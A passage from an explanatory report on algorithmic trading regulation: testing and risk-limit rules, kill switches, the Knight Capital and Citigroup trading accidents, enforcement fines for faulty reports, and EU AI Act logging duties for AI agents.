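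In place of Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed three general principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges would have to adopt rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the principles left out Regulation AT's requirements for testing and monitoring algorithms. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that they do not specifically target algorithmic trading.

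The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, while technology and markets kept changing. He said exchanges understood their own systems better than the regulator did and needed freedom to adapt. He denied that this was "light touch" regulation, arguing that the CFTC could still inspect exchanges and punish those whose measures were unreasonable.

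Tarbert's objection is reasonable against a fixed list of controls but much weaker against testing requirements. RTS 6 requires a test method, a separate environment and a named person's approval, but it doesn't specify the technology a firm must use. These duties still make sense years later. The American principles largely leave it to each exchange to decide whether its members must test their systems, and Tarbert noted that some exchanges already required testing for certain kinds of access.

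The dispute also suggests that regulators should be careful about what they ask to see. European supervisors can demand descriptions from firms. These reveal less than the code and are easier to understand, but an investigator who suspects deception may still need the code.

### Would outside approval work better?

Self-certification creates a conflict of interest. Firm M pays for every extra test and loses money until SLICER12 launches, but other traders bear much of the cost if the program disrupts the market. An outside examiner would have less reason to overlook a fault. An examiner could also catch the kinds of failings the FCA found, such as a test with too few scenarios, before launch.

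The main difficulty is the number of changes. A firm that adjusted 200 programs every week would need more than 10,000 approvals a year. A regulator could limit approval to material changes, but the firm would normally decide which changes were material, so the system would still depend on the firm's honesty. Approval could also make it less clear who is responsible. If SLICER12 caused a crash, Firm M could point out that the regulator had approved it, an excuse it doesn't have under RTS 6.

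An examiner who looked at one program at a time would also miss the interactions that made the flash crash so severe. An exchange could test for such interactions by having several members connect their programs to the same simulated market and then making prices fall suddenly. Firms would not have to hand over their code, since they could connect to the exchange's systems as they already do for conformance tests. RTS 7 requires exchanges to offer test facilities but not to run joint tests like this. The results would depend on whether firms connected the programs they actually use, and rivals might try to learn about one another's strategies.

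Checking a sample of firms' tests of individual programs would be more practical than approving every launch. Supervisors or exchanges could select some declarations each year, ask for the test results behind them and repeat a few of the tests. Firms would not know which declarations would be chosen, so they would have more reason to test all their programs properly. External auditors could do some of this work. Some firms in the FCA's review used external auditors, whose reports often led to recommendations and a list of actions for the firm to complete.

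The UK is unlikely to introduce prior approval soon. In its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (March 2026), the FCA promised to keep monitoring firms' use of algorithms but also described a general move towards "fewer prescriptive or pre-emptive checks" in these markets.

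## How do trading limits and kill switches work, and when have they failed?

Trading limits block an order before it reaches the market, while a kill switch cancels orders already waiting there. Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, had several limits in place on 1 August 2012, but none could stop the program that had failed. The firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading.

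### The checks an order passes

When a trading firm's algorithm sends an order to sell shares through a broker's connection to an exchange, the firm, the broker and the exchange can each reject it. A market-wide halt can also stop everyone from trading.

| Check | What it covers | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's limits | The firm's own orders, through all its brokers | Is this order far larger than usual? |
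| Broker's limits | All orders that clients send through the broker | Would this order take the client over its credit limit? |
| Exchange's limits | All orders on that exchange | Is this member sending too many orders per second? |
| Market-wide halt | Prices across the whole market | Has the main share index fallen too far? |

Each check misses some risks. For example, a firm with a $10 million limit at each of three brokers could build a $30 million position without any broker blocking an order.

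The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to apply four limits to their orders. A price collar blocks orders priced outside a set range. The other three cap an order's value in money, its size in shares, and the number of messages the firm sends to place, change or cancel orders. Firms need to cap both value and size because share prices differ so much. An order for 50,000 shares costs €100,000 at €2 each but €25 million at €500. Firms must also have a throttle that disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Each firm chooses the figures for its limits and throttle.

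### The broker's checks

Before the Market Access Rule banned naked access, some US brokers trusted clients to check their own orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

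Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), credit and capital limits apply to each client and to the broker itself. The broker must reject orders with a suspicious price or size, as well as apparent duplicates, and it must check bursts of orders as well as single ones. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The broker must keep exclusive control of these checks, so a client can't loosen them. The one exception is that the broker can let a client run some of the regulatory checks, such as whether the final customer may trade a particular share, if the client is also a registered broker-dealer and knows that customer better than the broker does. The broker can't hand over the checks on credit, capital, price and size.

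Brokers can formally comply with the rules without understanding their own limits. FINRA's *Market Access* describes firms that relied on vendors' tools without knowing how the checks worked. Others let a trading venue set the capital limits for their bond orders, and some weren't sure what their limits were.

RTS 6 has a similar rule for European firms that give clients direct access to an exchange. Clients' orders must pass through the firm's controls, even if the clients have their own, and only the firm may change the limits.

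### The exchange's limits and market-wide halts

European exchanges repeat some of these checks. The EU's RTS 7 requires them to cap the number of orders each member sends per second and to reject orders that breach set limits on price, value or size. A member can ask the exchange to let a particular order through in exceptional circumstances.

Exchanges must also be able to halt or restrict trading automatically at any time during trading hours. Such a halt applies to everyone, including traders whose programs are working properly. In the US, a large enough fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading on all exchanges. In March 2020, a 7 per cent fall triggered a 15-minute halt on four days. Under the rules at the time, a 13 per cent fall would have triggered another, and a 20 per cent fall would have closed the market for the day.

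RTS 7 lets European exchanges keep the exact settings of their halts secret. Secrecy makes it harder for a manipulator to trigger a halt on purpose, but it also stops honest firms from testing their programs against the real thresholds. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) proposed new rules on halts, RTS 7a. According to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*, the new rules would give exchanges more detailed guidance on setting the thresholds and clearer duties to disclose them to regulators and the public.

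### Hard and soft blocks

In its 2026 briefing, ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader first. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well.

Suppose Firm M wants to sell 50,000 shares at about €20 each. It has set a soft block at €1.5 million per order and a hard block at €5 million.

| Trader enters | Value | Result |
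|---|---|---|
| 50,000 shares | €1 million | The order goes to the exchange |
| 100,000 shares | €2 million | Soft block: the trader sees a warning and can correct or confirm the order |
| 500,000 shares | €10 million | Hard block: the system rejects the order |

The hard block catches the extra zero in the last row. The soft block depends on the trader's attention, and a trader who sees the same warning twenty times a day may confirm the order without reading it. ESMA therefore recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. Warnings of this kind failed to stop Citigroup's error of May 2022, which the next section covers.

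A trader might try to get round the hard block by splitting the 500,000 shares into ten orders of 50,000, each worth only €1 million. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the original "parent" order as well as to the smaller "child" orders, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but the risk managers must check it and a designated person must authorise it. The limits also miss some mistakes. If the trader bought 50,000 shares instead of selling them, the order would be worth €1 million and neither block would stop it.

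### What a kill switch cancels, and who can use it

RTS 6 requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel a firm's orders at any or all of the venues it uses. If SLICER12 malfunctioned, Firm M could cancel only that program's orders, all orders from one trader, trading desk or client, all orders at one exchange, or every order it had anywhere. To cancel selectively, Firm M must know immediately which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, which is the same identifying information an audit trail needs.

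RTS 6 requires the firm to have a written policy on using the switch. The firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or always be able to reach someone who does. RTS 6 doesn't specify who at the firm may use it.

Exchanges have a kill switch too. They can cancel a member's orders if the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself, if the order book contains orders duplicated by mistake, or if the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member.

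Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can use the kill switch. RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk-control team that doesn't answer to the trader to monitor it in real time. The separate team is useful because stopping the algorithm may cost the trader money. ESMA says that the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough for this role, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

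The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but RTS 6 sets no deadline for that and doesn't require the alert to trigger the kill switch. In the SEC's example, the faulty algorithm would place $30 million of orders in those five seconds. If a person took another minute to react, the total would reach $390 million. An alert therefore can't replace a hard block, which stops orders without waiting for a person to react.

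The kill switch cancels waiting orders, but a faulty program can send new ones a moment later unless the firm also shuts down or disconnects the program. RTS 6 treats shutting down the program as a separate duty. Neither step reverses completed trades.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, split parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to an old SMARS function called Power Peg.

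Knight's Power Peg function used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They meant to delete the Power Peg code so that the setting would activate the new function instead. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that this server still had the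 Power Peg code.

Between about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9.30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders for each, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

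Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight left SMARS connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers still had Power Peg, and new orders now activated it there as well.

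In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, somewhat above the $440 million many accounts give.

Because of Knight's trading, some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

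In the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a much stronger financial reason to prevent the fault than any likely fine, yet the fault still occurred, so self-interest alone doesn't guarantee good controls.

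### Which control would have stopped it?

Knight missed a chance to prevent or limit the loss at each of the following points.

| When | Missing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A retest of Power Peg after Knight moved the counter | Staff learn that the function can't stop |
| 27–31 July 2012 | A second technician's check | Staff find the server without the new code |
| 8.01–9.30 a.m., 1 August | An alert that someone has to act on | Staff have up to 89 minutes to fix the fault |
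| First excess orders | A comparison of child orders with their parent order | SMARS can't trade more than customers asked for |
| Next few seconds | A hard block on Knight's total position | SMARS stops when Knight reaches the limit |
| When staff saw the positions | Clear instructions on when to disconnect SMARS | Trading stops well before 45 minutes |

Having a second technician review the deployment would have been the cheapest fix. Comparing child and parent orders would have been the most valuable, because it would have worked whatever had gone wrong inside SMARS, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

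An ordinary cap on order size would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight also had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as all 212 did. An index-based halt would probably not have helped either. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so its effects on an index would largely have cancelled out.

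Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so even a $100 million limit on its total position would have stopped SMARS in about 40 seconds. Knight had the technology, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the Market Access Rule. But the review mainly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, although the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied.

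Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

### The cost of stopping late or by mistake

If a firm stops a trading program late, it is left with the trades the program has already made. When Knight finally stopped SMARS, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, whose value changed with the market and which it could not get rid of by cancelling orders.

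Using a kill switch by mistake can create a new risk. Suppose Firm M buys €10 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program is working correctly, but someone misreads an alert and uses the kill switch when the firm has sold only €4 million of the futures. The remaining €6 million of shares is unprotected, so a 3 per cent fall would cost Firm M €180,000.

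A shutdown can also hurt other traders. If a market maker cancels all its quotes, sellers have one fewer buyer, and in the flash crash many market makers withdrew at once. To limit this danger, RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down a program without causing disorderly trading, to have a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test these arrangements every year.

Firms can reduce the cost of a false alarm by stopping only the program or desk that seems to be at fault, but they shouldn't wait for a full diagnosis before acting. Knight lost far more by keeping SMARS connected while technicians searched for the cause than it would have lost by disconnecting it for an hour. SMARS handled about 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it for that long would have cost Knight some business and annoyed its customers.

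### Do limits and halts reduce harm?

Regulators have better evidence that firms have these controls than that the controls reduce harm. In its 2025 review, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms. Many ran the checks on an internal server so that orders breaching a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. Neither this review nor the 2024 exercise by ESMA and national supervisors compared losses or market disruption with and without the controls.

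The E-Mini halt of 6 May 2010 is more direct evidence for trading halts, since prices steadied when trading resumed five seconds later. But buyers might have returned then anyway, and we can't rule that out from a single halt. Knight's case is stronger evidence for position limits. The fault would have continued until somebody intervened, and simple arithmetic shows how early a limit would have stopped it.

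Firms could supply better evidence from their own records. ESMA expects them to count how often each control is triggered, but a high count might mean that the control catches many errors or that it blocks many sensible orders. Regulators could ask what happened to the blocked orders. The control was probably catching mistakes if traders usually corrected or abandoned them, but the limit was probably too tight if traders usually got permission to send the same order again.

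## What does the enforcement record show?

Regulators fine firms for faulty records even when nothing has gone wrong in the market. The largest fines for weak trading limits came after accidents. The table is a selection of cases, so it can't show how often firms break each rule.

| Duty | Date | Firm (regulator) | Breach | Market accident | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2015 | Goldman Sachs unit (FINRA) | Faulty OATS reports for over eight years | None reported | $1.8 million |
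| Records | Sept 2019 | Goldman Sachs (CME Group) | Incomplete audit trail for futures | None reported | $2,000 |
| Records | Sept 2023 | Goldman Sachs (SEC) | At least 22,192 faulty blue-sheet replies | None reported | $6 million |
| Records | Oct 2024 | Citadel Securities (FINRA) | 42.2 billion inaccurate CAT events | None reported | $1 million |
| Records | Oct 2024 | IMC (FINRA) | Late or inaccurate CAT reports | None reported | $1.2 million |
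| Records | Jan 2025 | Infinox (FCA) | 46,053 missing trade reports | None reported | £99,200 |
| Records | May 2025 | Goldman Sachs (FINRA) | 36.6 billion inaccurate CAT events | None reported | $1.45 million |
| Limits | 2013 | Knight Capital (SEC) | Inadequate controls on orders | $460 million loss | $12 million |
| Limits | May 2024 | Citigroup, London (FCA) | Missing and badly set blocks | $48 million loss | £27.8 million |
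| Limits and testing | May 2024 | Citigroup, London (PRA) | The same, plus poor testing | Same accident | £33.9 million |
| Limits | May 2024 | Citigroup, Germany (BaFin) | Inadequate limits | Same accident | €13 million |

### Fines for faulty CAT reports

Citadel Securities began reporting to the CAT in June 2020. Over the next four years it misreported 42.2 billion order events and made 33 different types of error, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). The firm had built its own reporting system to prepare, according to FX News Group's *Citadel Securities to pay $1M fine for alleged FINRA rule violations*. FINRA fined Citadel Securities $1 million and fined another trading firm, IMC, in the same month, according to Price's *FINRA Fines Citadel Securities, IMC Over Audit Trail Reporting* (2024).

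Reuters attributed Goldman's 36.6 billion errors to faulty code and described them as misreported trades. According to FX News Group's *FINRA censures, fines Goldman Sachs for alleged rule violations*, FINRA's finding was about order events. One order can produce a dozen such events. Citadel Securities' 42.2 billion errors amount to less than 0.04 per cent of the events the CAT took in during 2022 alone, but they were all in one firm's records.

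Another case shows how an error can get past the CAT's automatic checks. FindKnowDo's *NYSE Texas Fines Firm for CAT Trade Reporting Failures* describes an unnamed firm whose software put a zero in the tenths-of-a-second field of its timestamps. The firm reported about 14.8 billion events to the CAT with the wrong time. The times could be off by up to nine-tenths of a second, 18 times the permitted clock error, but they were still valid entries. The firm also failed to report about 16.2 billion cancelled routes over nearly two years.

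For a long time the firm didn't compare the data the CAT had accepted with its own records. When it started, staff checked three records a quarter by hand. The firm later introduced automatic daily checks. It paid $200,000.

FINRA brought 35 trade-reporting cases in 2025, with fines totaling about $5.9 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The Goldman fine made up nearly a quarter of that sum.

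### How the FCA calculated Infinox's fine

Infinox is a London broker that sells contracts for difference, which let clients bet on an asset's price without owning it. When it began offering contracts on single shares in October 2022, one employee had to work out by hand which trades the firm should report, and nobody checked the result. Infinox sent no reports for an account that handled about 60 per cent of this business. Over six months it failed to file 46,053 reports, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025).

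An outside reviewer pointed out the gap to Infinox on 16 March 2023, but Infinox didn't tell the FCA. FCA staff noticed a discrepancy themselves and contacted the firm on 5 May. Infinox first estimated that about 6,000 reports were missing and took a year to give a complete figure.

The FCA started from £2 for each missing report, or £92,106 in total. It took 20 per cent of that to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then added 10 per cent for aggravating factors, including Infinox's slowness to report the problem, which gave £20,263. The FCA worried that firms might see such a fine as "a cost of doing business", so it multiplied the sum by seven. A 30 per cent discount for settling early brought the fine down to £99,200.

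The FCA called this its first enforcement action for trade reporting since the current rules became UK law.

### How Citigroup turned a $58 million order into $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London arm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order became a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

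The trader checked the order's size, but a data fault hid the mistake. The field that normally displayed the basket's value relied on a price feed that was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

At 8.56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or click "Override soft warnings", and chose the override without reading the full list. A second box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

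| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest went to a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
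| The others stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, some of them from orders that the controls later suspended.

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket's value. They rejected any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Citigroup had set the $2 billion limit far too high, and cut it to $250 million three days after the accident.

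Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, low enough to have stopped the entire order. A second hard block, which rejected any order for more than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily trading volume, would also have stopped it, but Citigroup applied that block only to orders that bypassed its algorithms.

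The soft warnings did not stop any of the trade. One was for baskets above $100 million, but because of the missing price data it showed only that the total "cannot be found". The trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

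The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread its sales over the rest of the day, and this slow pace probably prevented a much larger loss. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15 per cent. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more orders.

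The staff who should have noticed the problem didn't. The people who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and the team covering for them received 284 alerts about large orders within seconds but didn't pass them on. As the market fell, the covering team called other desks and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email about the problem at 9.31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

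The trader discovered the mistake at 9.07 on a screen that displayed the desk's overall risk, and cancelled the order at 9.10 after several attempts. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the fall "coincided" with Citigroup's trading, but does not say Citigroup caused it. Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Four years of warnings

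The PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls since 2018, and so had the firm's own auditors.

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | A large client order goes wrong and costs Citigroup $2.7 million |
| Nov 2019 | The PRA tells Citigroup that its controls are substantially weak |
| Aug 2020 | Internal auditors find that nobody reviews traders' decisions to override soft blocks |
| March 2021 | Citigroup assesses itself against 11 concerns the PRA has raised with the industry, and finds weaknesses in all 11 |
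| May 2021 | A bug that had disabled a check on duplicates lets an algorithm send more than a million orders for one stock |
| Nov 2021 | The PRA tells Citigroup that its controls still fall short |

The May 2021 incident had a lot in common with Knight Capital's. Citigroup had switched off a check it thought was redundant, a software bug switched off others too, and nobody noticed for four months. The program then sent about 600 orders a second until the exchange spotted the problem. Citigroup's monitoring did not detect it because the disabled control could not raise an alert.

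Citigroup drew up 59 improvements after its 2021 self-assessment, and the PRA acknowledges that the bank fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors had found. But it still hadn't given its London desk the hard block that its New York desk already had.

### The three Citigroup fines

The FCA and the PRA both based their fines on the revenue of the part of the business where the accident happened.

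| Step | FCA | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue used | £480.8 million, from May 2013 | £242 million, for 2021 |
| Percentage for seriousness | 15% | 25% |
| Starting figure | £72.1 million | £60.5 million |
| Reduction for other factors | 45% | 20% |
| Discount for settling | 30% | 30% |
| Final fine | £27.8 million | £33.9 million |

Each regulator reduced its fine partly because the other was also fining Citigroup. It makes sense to avoid punishing a firm twice for the same failure, but if both regulators discount for the overlap, the combined fine may be too low.

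Germany's BaFin fined Citigroup's German company €12,975,000 on 24 May 2024 (BaFin's *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024)). BaFin held the company responsible even though it had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024). The maximum fine was €5 million or 10 per cent of total revenue (BaFin), so BaFin must have used the revenue-based limit.

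Citi's two UK fines totaled $78.5 million and were among the largest in the UK for control failures since the 2008–2009 financial crisis, according to Daily Sabah's *UK regulators slap Citi with $79M fine over trading, control failures*. Sims and Huebner's *Citigroup fined $14 million in Germany for regulatory lapses* calls the German fine the largest ever imposed under BaFin's consumer protection division.

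Citigroup's three fines totalled almost twice its trading loss, whereas Knight's fine was less than 3 per cent of its loss. The UK fines equalled about a quarter of the £242 million the business earned in 2021, but they were small for a bank of Citigroup's size.

### Have regulators punished bad testing before an accident?

None of the fines in the table was for poor testing alone. The PRA found that Citigroup had breached its testing rule, but only after the accident. Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never followed an order through all of them. Doing so could have shown what happened to a huge order after a trader overrode the soft warnings.

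In September 2021, eight months before the accident, Citigroup's auditors found that staff couldn't demonstrate adequate annual testing of trading controls or adequate testing of material changes to electronic trading systems. The public might never have learned about this if the trader hadn't typed 58 million into the wrong field.

The Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case. Until then, the PRA had therefore never used those rules to fine a firm for poor testing that hadn't yet led to an accident. Another regulator may have done so, particularly one in a smaller EU country. In the US, FINRA can't fine a firm just for departing from its guidance on testing.

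Test records are harder to police than trade reports because they stay inside the firm. The FCA could see from its own data that some of Infinox's reports were missing, but it would have to ask a firm for its test results and then judge whether the tests were good enough. A regulator that relied on AI developers' own tests would have the same problem.

### Are the fines big enough to change behaviour?

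Fines matter most when a firm would otherwise lose little by breaking the rules. Unlike Knight, a firm that sends inaccurate reports to the CAT loses nothing in the market, so its main financial reasons to report accurately are the threat of a fine and the cost of correcting errors.

| Firm | Records affected | Fine | Fine per million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed firm (NYSE Texas) | 31 billion | $200,000 | about $6 |
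| Citadel Securities | 42.2 billion | $1 million | about $24 |
| Goldman Sachs (2025) | 36.6 billion | $1.45 million | about $40 |
| Infinox | 46,053 | £99,200 | about £2.2 million |

The comparison exaggerates the difference in severity, because Infinox left out whole reports of completed trades, while most of the American errors were in individual details of order events. Regulators also can't sensibly charge £2 for each of 42 billion events. But the fines are low for firms of this size. Citadel Securities' fine was about $240,000 for each year of inaccurate reporting. If better checks would have cost more than that per year, a firm that cared only about the fine would have saved money by skipping them, even if it was certain to be caught.

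Goldman's history also suggests that fines have had limited effect. National Law Review lists sanctions against the firm in 2006, 2010 and 2014, but the failures continued for another eight years. The SEC's 2023 case covered faulty blue sheets from November 2012 to October 2022, a period in which Goldman sent deficient data in reply to at least 43 per cent of the SEC's requests. BrokeAndBroker's *Wall Street Regulators Provide Express Check-Out Line for Goldman Sachs* gives the penalty in that case as $6 million.

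A FINRA fine of $1.8 million for faulty OATS reports in 2015 didn't prevent Goldman's later CAT errors either. Goldman's smallest fine was the $2,000 in CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2019), for gaps in an audit trail of futures orders over more than a year. Goldman probably didn't find the fines painful, or it would have fixed its blue sheets in less than ten years. Still, a very large broker has more chances to make mistakes than a small one, and Goldman might have made even more without the fines.

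The FCA's approach to Infinox is better, because the FCA raised the fine after deciding that the original amount wouldn't deter other firms. But the multiplier of seven looks arbitrary, because the FCA didn't publish an estimate of how much Infinox had saved by not checking its reports, or of how likely the FCA was to catch such a breach.

### Why are there so few cases about limits and testing?

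Most firms may be complying. That is plausible for trading limits, since the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms in its 2025 review. It is less plausible for testing, because the FCA found weaknesses there at some of the same firms.

Regulators may also be missing breaches. The unnamed firm in the NYSE Texas case failed to report cancelled routes for nearly two years, although the exchanges and FINRA already had the rest of its data. Poor testing leaves no such record, so regulators probably miss more of it.

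Regulators may also be correcting problems in private. Almost everything the PRA told Citigroup between 2018 and 2022 became public only through the fine. Other firms may have received similar criticism, fixed their controls in time and never appeared in a public notice. Citigroup's case shows that a basic control can stay missing despite years of private criticism, but not how often private supervision fails, because the successes stay confidential.

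The number of cases also depends on how much enforcement regulators choose to do. FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), which linked the fall to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. The totals cover every kind of misconduct by brokers, and the 22 per cent fall does not show that brokers behaved better.

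Regulators have probably issued few fines over testing more because they struggle to detect failures and correct them privately than because firms comply well. After its 2025 review, for example, the FCA gave firms private feedback on their weaknesses. We can't tell from published fines how many other firms have similar weaknesses, or how many accidents their tests have prevented.

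## What should an AI agent's audit trail record, and who should hold it?

An AI agent's audit trail should record the user's instruction, the versions of the agent and its model, the agent's permissions, each tool it called, any work it passed to another agent, and the outcome. The companies that run agents should usually hold these records and produce them when a regulator asks. EU law will require some of this, but only for certain agents and not before December 2027.

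### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Any other system needs a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which gives companies far more discretion than the CAT's 400-page manual gives brokers.

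The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (activemind.legal's *Article 19*). The deployer, which uses the system, has the same minimum under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is shorter than the three years for most CAT data and the five years for high-frequency traders' records in the EU.

The words "under its control" also matter, because an agent often combines one company's model with a second company's software and a third company's tools. Each company could keep its own logs for six months without anyone holding the full history. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen existing knowledge gaps between these companies. The model's developer usually has more technical expertise, while the deployer knows more about what the agent is doing.

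The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses, in fields such as education, employment and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products.

### Which agents fall outside the Act's logging rules

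The Act has no separate category for agents (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026), so an agent must keep logs only if it counts as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that only books travel would probably be exempt.

A general assistant that books travel might not be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested that the system could be used for them. The guidelines aren't binding, but on this reading two agents could make the same booking and only one would have to log it, depending on how each company describes its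 product.

Some transparency duties still apply to agents that are not high-risk. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), people must be told that they are dealing with an AI, and synthetic content must carry a machine-readable mark. Neither duty would help an investigator reconstruct a failed payment.

Older systems are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies will probably dispute whether replacing an agent's underlying model is a significant change, much as trading firms can dispute when a changed program needs a new algorithm tag.

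Private users have no duty to keep logs either, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, leaves out personal, non-professional activity. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the provider may have no logs to keep. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider, and proposes software that would give users a verifiable record of what their agents did. The software wouldn't help much against users who want to hide what their agents did, because they could choose not to install it.

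### What the standards and guidance add

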